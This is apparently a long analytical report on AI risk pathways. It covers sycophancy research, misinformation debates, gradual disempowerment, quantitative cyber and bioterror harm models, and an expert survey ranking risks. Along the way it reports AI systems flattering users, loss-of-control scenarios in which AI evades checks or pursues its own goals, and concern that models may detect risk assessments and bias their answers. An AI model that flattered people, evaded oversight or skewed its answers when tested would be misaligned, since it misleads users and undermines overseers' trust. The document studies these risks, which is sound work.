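AI models also flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the AI more. A company that trains its model on users'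 approval will therefore tend to make it more flattering without intending to, much as a faulty grader can teach a model the wrong aim. The experiments measured people's stated intentions shortly after they read the answers, which may overstate the effect on real friendships.

There is some evidence that AI makes people's work more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that writers who got story ideas from AI produced stories that readers rated more highly but that were more similar to one another. Nobody has shown the same effect for political opinions. If AI did make those more alike, many people would pick up the same mistake from one popular model, and they would be less likely to notice it by comparing notes.

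### Are the fears overstated?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, and that a small minority of people consumed most of them, usually because the stories suited what they already believed. If demand limits how much misinformation people consume, a larger supply of better-written falsehoods changes little. The influence campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed since then mostly support this argument.

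Others reply that studies of single campaigns can't detect slow damage to what a society knows. An experiment compares people who saw certain content with people who didn't. If trust in evidence is falling across a whole country, it falls in both groups, so comparing them won't reveal the decline. A company's investigation also ends when it bans the accounts, long before any effect on public trust would be measurable.

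This reply is right about the method, but people can use it to explain away almost any reassuring result. Americans' trust in the news media had been falling for decades before ChatGPT, so a further fall wouldn't show that AI was responsible. Better evidence would come from testing the same people every year on whether they can tell real reports from fake ones without help, and from paying a random half of them to give up AI for a few months.

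For now, the sceptics have the better case on propaganda. They argue that willing audiences for it are hard to find. This argument is much weaker against the risks of people relying on AI and being flattered by it, because more than a billion people already use AI by choice.

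## The six pathways side by side, and how they feed one another

The six pathways compare roughly as follows.

| | Biological | Cyber | Loss of control | Economic | Political | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Someone who wants to kill | Criminals, spies, states | An AI system | Firms acting lawfully | A ruler, faction or company | Propagandists, or ordinary users |
| Capability | Biological advice | Finding flaws, working unaided | Working unaided, evading checks | Doing ordinary work cheaply | Replacing police, soldiers and officials | Fast, plausible argument and fakes |
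| What else it takes | Materials, laboratory skill | A weakly defended target | A wrong aim, access, failed oversight | Wide adoption | Existing power | An audience, or a habit of trust |
| Speed | Months to prepare, weeks to spread | Hours to weeks | Hours to years | Years, or hours for a market crash | Days for a coup, decades for erosion | Mostly years |
| Reach | Possibly global | One victim, or all who depend on it | One database, or everyone | Whole occupations | A country | Whole societies |
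| Can people undo it? | Not the deaths | Usually | Only at the mild end | Partly, with money | With difficulty | Nobody knows |
| Where to stop it | DNA orders, outbreak detection | The target's own systems | Permissions and isolation | Taxes, benefits, competition policy | Limits on what states automate | Product design |
| Evidence | Trials of single steps | Strong for ordinary attacks, weak for huge ones | Good for misbehaviour, none for catastrophe | Good on jobs, unclear on AI's share | Single steps only | Good on persuasion, weak on lasting harm |

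The evidence is best for the harms that are easiest to repair, such as everyday cyberattacks. Nobody can collect data on an automated dictatorship until one exists. Thin evidence about the worst harms is therefore not a sign that they are either likely or unlikely.

How quickly a harm unfolds affects how governments respond. An attack that shuts a hospital demands an immediate response, whereas the response to a slow fall in hiring is easy to put off. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical future government that keeps rushing relief to visibly collapsing industries while neglecting people's shrinking role in the economy, which is a familiar habit. Slow harm leaves more time for correction than a pandemic does, but only if someone notices it.

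*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural harm is the hardest to notice because culture shapes what people want. Unlike someone who loses a job, someone whose tastes have drifted towards whatever AI produces may feel only that they have changed their mind, so they never complain, boycott or vote against it. Awkwardly, this means contentment can be taken as a sign of harm. The argument also goes too far in places, since plenty of people resent the phone apps they can't put down.

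### Chin's seven dimensions

Chin describes each risk by seven properties instead of by its subject. Applied to weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear together) and to two forms of lost control, they give this result:

| Dimension | Weapons | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: does someone mean to cause harm? | Intentional | Variable | Unintentional |
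| Competency: does the AI succeed or fail at its task? | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Entity: do humans or AI systems cause it? | Humans | AI | Variable |
| Polarity: one agent, or several interacting? | One | One | Several |
| Linearity: a straight chain, or feedback loops? | Linear | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach: does harm spill over onto outsiders? | No | No | No |
| Order: a direct effect, or an effect of an effect? | Direct | Direct | Direct |

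By Chin's account, sudden loss of control differs from gradual loss of control on four dimensions and from weapons on only two, although a list of topics would group the two forms of lost control together. Chin chooses remedies by where a risk falls on these dimensions. Vetting customers helps against people who intend harm, so it does little about gradual loss of control, which calls for mapping the interactions among many systems and institutions.

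Several of the entries are hard to defend. The "no" for reach is as odd for sudden loss of control as it is for a contagious pathogen, because Chin's example of sudden loss of control ends in human extinction, which would kill people who had never used an AI system. "Linear" suits Chin's historical example of a biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others, since anthrax doesn't spread from person to person. It doesn't suit a contagious disease, because each infection causes more in a feedback loop. Chin also treats cyberattacks as the work of a single agent, which fits neither the ARTEX campaigns nor the attack on Hugging Face.

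Chin's summary table and main text classify gradual loss of control differently. The text describes both competency and order as "variable". Its classification of order is more convincing, because Chin's example of an indirect effect, political breakdown after mass unemployment, closely resembles the gradual scenario.

Chin accepts that the dimensions are subjective. Most of these problems arise because one label has to cover a whole topic, even though anthrax and smallpox need different labels. The dimensions work better as questions about a particular scenario.

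### How one harm leads to another

Harms can occur together because they depend on the same AI capability, and one harm can also cause another. Chin calls several risks unfolding at once a "polycrisis".

Suppose a new disease is spreading and infections double every four days. A criminal gang encrypts the computers of the laboratories that process test results, and health officials cannot see where the outbreak is for eight days. By then infections have quadrupled. The gang may have wanted only a ransom, and the disease may be natural, but an attacker who had released the pathogen would have a reason to cause the same delay.

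Distrust can have a similar effect without any attack. Suppose each infected person normally infects two others, but someone who follows official advice infects only 0.5 on average. If 80% of people follow the advice, the average is 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. If only half do, the average is 1.25 and it grows. A moderate loss of trust can therefore turn a containable outbreak into an epidemic. In the same way, a containable problem could grow if too few people followed a warning to disconnect infected computers or withdraw a faulty AI system.

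Job losses can weaken political checks by making a government less dependent on its citizens' taxes. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI, argues that governments should pass such a tax before they lose their reasons to look after citizens, because afterwards they may not bother. The point about timing is good, but the evidence is careless. The paper lists Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, although Oman cut child mortality sharply under an autocrat.

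*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that evidence for one link doesn't establish the whole chain. There is good evidence that attackers use AI to break into networks, but none that such an attack has made an epidemic worse. Some links also reduce risk. A frightening cyberattack may prompt thousands of organisations to repair their systems, which would make the next attack less likely to succeed.

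### Competition as a multiplier

Competition between developers makes every pathway more dangerous, so *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists race dynamics separately from misuse, misalignment and systemic risks.

Competition can increase risk along several pathways at once by shortening safety testing. If each week of testing lets a developer find and fix a fifth of the serious faults still in a model, about 7% remain after twelve weeks. If the developer stops after four weeks because a rival has launched, 41% remain. Those faults might include a gap in a biology filter, a tendency to attack strangers' computers and a habit of flattering users. Competition also pushes firms to replace staff, and armies to replace soldiers, with AI before anyone has worked out the consequences.

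Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, one of which was competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that this competition would cause catastrophic harm within five years if no new safeguards were added. That figure shouldn't be added to the figures for weapons or dangerous capabilities, because the same harm could be counted more than once. If a model released too early helped someone build a weapon, for example, the resulting deaths would count under all three headings.

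### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks, and links between harms are central to the distinction. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt event, usually the act of a superintelligent AI, that causes extinction or permanent collapse. The harm starts with one system and spreads almost everywhere at once. An accumulative risk starts with many systems and spreads through particular sectors. It grows as many smaller disruptions interact and weaken society, until some trigger causes a collapse that society can't recover from.

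Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a thought experiment about 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and fakes have made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and governments dealing with their own emergencies can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

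Both kinds of catastrophe can begin with a sudden event, but they differ in how large a shock society could have absorbed beforehand. Suppose a region has 100 hospital beds and normally needs 80. It can cope with either an outbreak that brings in 15 more patients or a cyberattack that closes 15 beds. If both happen together, it has 85 beds for 95 patients. Analysts who studied each threat separately would have judged the region safe.

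One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis becomes global. But the pandemic is also evidence of resilience, since trade and government continued and vaccines also spread internationally. The reply therefore supports the claim of a global catastrophe more strongly than the claim of extinction or permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis that claims only catastrophe, which is easier to defend.

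### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes how people could lose control without any triggering event. It starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and spend money, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. If AI supplies the work and thought, one of the main reasons these systems serve people disappears.

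The early stages look like success, because a bank whose AI trades better than people makes more money, and its rivals buy similar systems. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price falls, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. The AI systems follow instructions and have no hidden plan, but they pursue measures of success, such as profit or viewing time, that gradually diverge from what is good for people.

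People can usually use their influence over one system to repair another. Workers who lose their wages can vote for better benefits, and voters whose government ignores them can strike. Both remedies depend on a culture in which people expect to be in charge. If the economy, government and culture all stop depending on people at around the same time, people can no longer use one to repair another.

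*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests how this could begin in ordinary workplaces. Teams of people and AI might produce work that reflects human values less well than the work of people alone, yet still win customers because they are faster. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents the core of the argument as a mathematical model in which a person's reliance on an AI adviser changes over time. Even a system that can only give advice gains influence if people come to rely on it more.

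In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, handing over decisions counts as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic way of taking them back. A city that lets AI run its buses is not permanently disempowered if it keeps staff who could run them and a contract it can cancel.

### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-enabled coups*, gives the fullest criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that the income would go to the owners of capital, who are also people. A few of them would become enormously powerful. He considers this a concentration of power rather than a loss of control by humanity as a whole.

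Kulveit answers in *Also very rough response* that owning something on paper may not mean controlling it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has little say in how the government spends them. Property also depends on a state that enforces it. Davidson objects that this is already true. A colleague replying for Kulveit says the stakes would be higher, because a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, unlike a pensioner who loses their pension.

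Another participant in the discussion notes a weakness in the comparison with kings. English kings didn't gradually become irrelevant. Charles I was executed, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave up power with those examples in mind.

Davidson also doubts that the heads of a few governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control, because they could ask a truthful AI where events were heading and agree to stop. One of the paper's defenders replies that they might not agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating. Some might also accept a century of wealth in return for letting their AI take over afterwards, which would put pressure on everyone else to do the same. This reply shows that coordination could fail, not that it probably would. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power after developers have solved the technical problem of alignment is about ten times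 less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

The two sides also disagree about culture. Davidson expects people with money to keep demanding films, news and ideas that are good for them. Kulveit replies that culture forms those demands, and cites anonymous accounts that influence what Elon Musk thinks even though the people running them have almost no money. But AI makes content cheap for everyone. If a small budget can buy material as engaging as anyone else's, people who want humans to stay in charge could compete with opponents who spend far more.

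People might also be able to solve a slow problem as it appears, with help from AI. That seems right for losses that show up in wages or tax records, but less so for losses that change what people want or leave nobody able to run things without AI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, which also applies to Kasirzadeh. Both scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the decline, as if people would not resist it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later attacked threshing machines. Hollywood writers won limits on AI by striking in 2023. The professionals whom AI threatens may be better able to organise than weavers were. Countries will also differ, since the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China controls companies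 more tightly.

Resistance makes a smooth, worldwide slide less likely but doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and expects that fear of advanced AI could set off serious conflict before the technology arrives. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers, so resistance is most likely to succeed early on.

Davidson's criticism is persuasive against the claim that every human would lose power, but it is much less reassuring for the majority who own little capital. He finds the argument he criticizes far more convincing as an account of how most people could lose influence while a few owners and officials keep theirs, without anyone planning to seize power.

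## Estimating the expected harm of a pathway

Knowing that cyberattacks are common and pandemics deadly doesn't settle whether a particular model is safe enough to release. Some analysts therefore try to put a number on each pathway. For an attack, the usual formula is

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the difference between this figure with AI and without it.

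In an invented example, criminals attack small clinics with ransomware 1,000 times a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $100 million a year. AI then lets the criminals launch 1,500 attacks a year and raises their success rate to 8%, which brings the expected harm to $240 million a year. The extra attacks alone would have added $50 million and the higher success rate alone $60 million, but together they add $140 million because the number of attacks is multiplied by the success rate.

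Suppose the clinics also use AI to find and repair flaws, and the success rate falls to 3%. The expected harm is then $90 million, which is less than before anyone had AI. An estimate that ignores defenders can be wrong about whether AI increases expected harm.

Expected harm is also only an average. An expected harm of $1 billion a year could come from thousands of frauds every year or from a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a trillion-dollar disaster, and a government would prepare for those very differently.

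### From test scores to probabilities

AI companies' safety policies mostly set limits on what a model can do, without calculating how much harm would follow. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to get from a test score to an amount of harm. They point to aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Their method has six steps:

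1. Choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into things people can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the risk without AI, from past incidents and expert advice.
4. Choose indicators, usually benchmarks (standard tests) that measure a relevant capability.
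5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if a model reached a given score.
6. Combine all the estimates, including their uncertainty, into a range for the total harm.

The fifth step, estimating how much a model would help attackers, is the hardest. Suppose attackers who break into a network currently manage to run their own code there half the time, and a new model can solve a hacking puzzle that took the fastest human team two hours. Each expert estimates how often attackers would succeed with that model's help, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then do the same for models that can solve harder puzzles. Afterwards they discuss their reasons and estimate again.

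In the sixth step, a computer picks a value from each of an expert's ranges, multiplies these values together and repeats this many times. The results support statements such as "there is a 10% chance of more than $5 billion in damage a year". Analysts can later enter a new model's score without consulting the experts again.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

The same team applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025): phishing by amateurs, data theft, the sale of access to hacked networks, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites, and espionage by the most capable states. The indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real flaws from programmes that pay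 people to report them.

Nine human experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. It had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make up to 50 estimates. To cover all nine scenarios, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

With the best AI of autumn 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for amateur phishing, because models could already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. The estimates were higher still for an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios AI increased expected harm mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others mainly by raising their success rate or the damage they did.

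Seven increases out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team had left out scenarios where they expected AI to make little difference. The two decreases, for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, are also doubtful. The AI estimators reasoned that 2025 tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also often replaced baseline ranges that had a long upper tail with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowers the average even if the best guess hardly changes.

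Both human experts and an AI made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower, by up to 70%. These quantities are multiplied together, so if all three were 70% lower, the product would be about 37 times lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the AI's.

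Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, and both made odd mistakes. One human expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert hadn't noticed the baseline. The AI sometimes predicted that a model able to solve a harder task would help attackers less. If the AI's ransomware estimates were too low, its estimates for the other eight scenarios may have been too low as well.

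Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and the figures are also out of date. Anterola and colleagues report that models could solve about 93% of Cybench by July 2026. At least on that benchmark, the estimates for an AI that has mastered the tests now fit current models better than the estimates labelled "state of the art".

### The price of public access

The harm a model causes may depend as much on who can use it as on what it can do. Anterola and colleagues estimate how much harm Claude Mythos Preview would add if the public could use it. They start with a worldwide cybercrime cost of $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. They then divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack.

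The estimate for password theft by phishing assumes a baseline of 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, or $80 billion a year. It then assumes that AI adds 16 million attempts with a 12% success rate, which adds $19.2 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, the estimated added harm is $67.9 billion a year.

They next apply a multiplier for the release condition, meaning who can reach the model and how.

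| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Some rows have a range because safeguards don't stop all attackers equally well. Vetting excludes nearly all petty criminals, for example, but a spy can pose as a legitimate customer.

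To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them ($1 billion divided by $67.9 billion).

Anterola and colleagues warn that the inputs are largely their own guesses and that nobody should base a release decision on them without independent checks. They offer the 1.5% as a target for auditors to test, and do not claim that any company's vetting achieves it. Uncertainty about the baseline alone could put the target anywhere from about 0.7% to 7%. They also estimate in two ways how often an AI-assisted attacker would take over a company's network. Using the model's results on a simulated network gives 60%, while multiplying the chances of the separate steps gives 8.4%.

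The calculation leaves out defenders' own use of AI. If that use cancelled three quarters of the added harm from phishing and other low-skill crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

The conclusion that Anterola and colleagues consider solid is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm, even with the lowest baseline in their range. But $1 billion is 0.2% of a $500 billion baseline, so almost any tool that made criminals slightly more productive would exceed the same threshold. The $1 billion threshold comes from a Californian law, where it refers to damage from a single incident, not a year of small frauds. By their own numbers, a model that had never completed the simulated attack would still add about $50 billion, so most of the estimated harm has little to do with advanced hacking skill.

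The calculation is more useful for showing auditors what to measure, such as how often vetting lets in a criminal, than for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for cyber that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. It would require extra safeguards once a model's success rate on the whole simulated attack is reliably above zero.

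### A survey about computer worms

Answering a narrower question takes fewer guesses. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the research centre GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) look only at worms that destroy or encrypt data. A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself. They estimate that, of two worms released in 2017, WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Worse versions could have done around $100 billion, since an accidental off switch halted WannaCry after seven hours.

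Both worms used exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group leaked the exploits in April 2017, and attackers had used them in both worms within two months. Attackers did the remaining work quickly once they had the exploits, which suggests that the exploits were the bottleneck. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" for one that works without any action by the victim, gives the attacker extensive control and affects more than 10 million computers.

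Their model has five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the leading cyber powers. For each class, they multiply the probability that its members could launch such a worm by the probability that at least one of them would want to. If the results are p₁ to p₅, then

P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

This method multiplies the annual probability of an attack by the damage it would cause. For example, a 20% chance of a $10 billion attack gives an expected loss of $2 billion a year. The method counts only the first major attack, because that attack could change the likelihood of later ones by prompting organisations to improve their security or by inspiring imitators.

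They then asked people to imagine that an AI model anyone could download without safeguards had enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) responded in mid-2025. A second round that winter had 17 respondents, only four of them experts.

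The model implies that AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first attack. Respondents also estimated the risk directly. Their median probability of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was about three times as high with AI as without it. Their median estimate of the total expected damage from such worms was two to five times as high with AI, reaching tens of billions of dollars.

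Both approaches give estimates in the billions of dollars. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the approaches aren't independent. The same small group supplied both sets of answers after reading a briefing by Halstead and Righetti, who also chose the damage figure in the model. Respondents disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. The median respondent thought that a closed AI model with safeguards and a four-month head start for vetted defenders would each reduce the risk, but respondents agreed little on how much.

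The median expert expected AI to reach the imagined level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. These forecasts predate Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now think the dates look conservative. They don't consider the condition met, because no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was public when they wrote, but they can't rule out that a downloadable model of the same ability would meet it. If downloadable models continue to trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI found, one that capable could arrive around the end of 2026.

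### Why biology and AI research have no such figure

Anterola and colleagues set no limit for biological weapons, partly because none of the three terms in the formula can be observed. The number of sophisticated attempts is close to zero, nobody has seen an AI-assisted attack succeed from beginning to end, and the death toll is hypothetical. Later incidents will reveal errors in an estimate for ransomware, but there may never be any incidents to correct an estimate for biological weapons.

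They also couldn't find a test that models haven't already mastered, that several organisations have validated, and that covers the whole pathway. To set a usable threshold, experts would have to estimate AI's effect on each stage and find, for example, that it doubled the chance of overall success mainly by helping with the practical stages. Nobody has yet published such estimates.

A rough conditional estimate is still possible. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The yearly chance that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion in damage a year. That implies around two million deaths per epidemic. Experts and forecasters who reviewed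 the work gave similar median estimates, with high uncertainty. An estimate like this is good enough to justify better trials and DNA screening, but it would be a poor basis for a rule that auditors have to enforce, because a company could dispute every input and nobody could prove the company wrong.

Automated AI research has no single harm to estimate and no historical precedent. Anterola and colleagues therefore measure the pace of progress instead of the harm, and propose a threshold of five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They calculate that Anthropic's models gained about 44 points a year on a combined index of test scores in the months up to Mythos Preview, compared with 16 before. That is 2.7 times as fast, well below the threshold. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled, which is also well below it.

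A regulator can apply this rule without knowing which harm will come first. But the number five comes from policies companies had already written, and nobody has calculated how much acceleration hospitals, software makers or governments could cope with.

### Rare events, adapting opponents and slow change

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list the remaining obstacles to such estimates. Some of its co-authors helped develop the six-step method.

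The most basic difficulty is that the events are rare. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Analysts can partially check a model by changing an uncertain input and seeing how much the estimate changes. If it changes little, an error in that input matters less. Researchers can also test one part of a pathway in a trial and compare the result with what people had expected. In the Boston laboratory trial, for example, far fewer novices succeeded than the researchers had planned for.

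A model also covers only the scenarios its makers included, so its total is often best read as a lower bound. A lower bound may be enough to decide which step to protect first, but it can't support a claim that an AI system is safe.

Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily improve its estimate. Five inputs form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten inputs form 45, but most models omit these correlations. Halstead and Righetti kept their model simple partly for this reason.

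Using AI to estimate harm saves time and money, but it is circular because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose danger is being estimated. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models may detect when they are taking part in a risk assessment and give biased answers. They recommend combining AI estimates with human oversight.

Another kind of error comes from ignoring how opponents adapt. A model that covers only break-ins through software flaws will overestimate the value of fixing those flaws, because attackers can switch to phishing. Attackers also change what they do after breaking in. The ransomware group Clop used to encrypt and steal its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it, which makes backups much less useful as a defence.

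Analysts can build such reactions into a model, but each one requires further guesses. They can instead update simple models often. Most workshop participants thought that new evidence, such as a much stronger AI model or an unfamiliar kind of attack, should trigger an update, and that a fixed schedule alone would not be enough.

The formula doesn't fit slow social change, because it requires countable attempts that either succeed or fail. An insurance company that stops replacing clerks who leave isn't attempting to harm anyone, and the effect of its decision depends on what thousands of other firms do. Murray and colleagues designed their method for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, though they have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. They don't claim that it works for diffuse risks such as labour market disruption, which Jackson and colleagues also leave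 out.

Economists can still calculate an expected loss in other ways. For example, someone who estimated a 30% chance that workers' share of US income would fall by five percentage points would get an expected shift of about $500 billion a year away from pay. That is about seven times the $67.9 billion figure for public access to Mythos Preview, but the comparison is misleading because the income would only change hands and both figures depend on guesses.

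Uneven coverage can also distort priorities. An official who has a dollar figure for cyberattacks but none for a seizure of power may treat the missing figure as zero. Several rough models of a single pathway can be useful even if their totals differ widely, because the same safeguard may reduce the risk most in all of them. They are much less useful for choosing between safeguards for different pathways, such as hospital cybersecurity and limits on automated policing. For those comparisons, researchers have mostly had to ask experts for their overall judgement.

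## How experts rank the pathways

Saeri and colleagues conducted the largest study to rank AI risks by asking experts. Between September and November 2025, 272 participants from 37 countries estimated how much harm each of the 24 risks in the MIT database might do over the next five years. Almost half of those who named an employer worked at universities, and nine worked at leading AI companies.

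### Three rounds of questions

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. After each round, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the anonymous reasons behind them, and the experts can then change their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group, and reading other people's reasons can clear up misunderstandings. One participant revised their scores for competition between developers after reading comments that traced severe harms back to it. The method doesn't force agreement, and the 214 experts who completed the third round still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe.

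For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The scale defined every level in ten areas, including deaths, financial loss, democratic norms and privacy. "Substantial" meant up to 99 deaths or $1 million to $100 million in losses. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or harm such as a global collapse of democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied.

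They did this for two scenarios. In one, organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe by 2030 for eight of the risks. The 17% figure for environmental harm comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

| Risk in the study | Pathway | No new safeguards | With safeguards |
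|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Biological, cyber, loss of control, epistemic | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Biological, cyber | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Political, economic | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Loss of control | About 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | None of the six | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Makes all six worse | 16.6% | 7% |
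| False information | Epistemic | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Economic | Over 11% | 11% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new safeguards, and all 24 at least a 5% chance even with them. The order at the top is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap a great deal. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, and the one for power centralisation from 12.1% to 24.8%.

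Saeri and colleagues list false information among the five most severe risks, although environmental harm and AI pursuing its own goals are more likely to cause catastrophe. They rank risks by average severity, on a scale from 1 for negligible harm to 5 for catastrophic harm. But each level is roughly a hundred times worse than the one below it, at least in financial terms. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, with an expected loss of at most $100 million. A risk with a 60% chance of negligible harm and a 40% chance of catastrophe scores only 2.6, but its expected loss is at least $40 billion. For large-scale harm, the chance of catastrophe is therefore more useful than average severity.

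In a separate question, each expert picked the risks that most concerned them, up to three of the 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), then power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Overreliance on AI came eighth, though it was twentieth by severity. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities made the top five on both lists, which is probably the study's most dependable result.

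### Problems with the figures

The study puts biological weapons and cyberattacks in the same category, so it has no estimate for either one alone. Another category, "dangerous capabilities", also covers both, along with deception and persuasion. "Power centralisation" includes the unfair sharing of AI's benefits, which is an economic harm. "False information" covers only errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, and propaganda falls under a different category.

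The scale also treats very different harms as equal. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the $100 billion financial threshold for a catastrophe. One expert objected that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, it would count as a catastrophe, even if the future was going well for most people. Another pointed out that cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than $20 billion a year, or more than $100 billion over five years. If everyone had read the scale that way, the average for weapons and cyberattacks would have been close to 100%. It was 21%, so the experts must have been answering somewhat different questions.

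Experts estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about. The number of self-declared experts ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks. Specialists know more, but some may have chosen to study a risk because it frightens them. The ranking may therefore reflect differences between the groups of experts as well as between the risks. If biologists are gloomier than economists, for example, biological risks would rank higher than economic ones even if they were equally severe.

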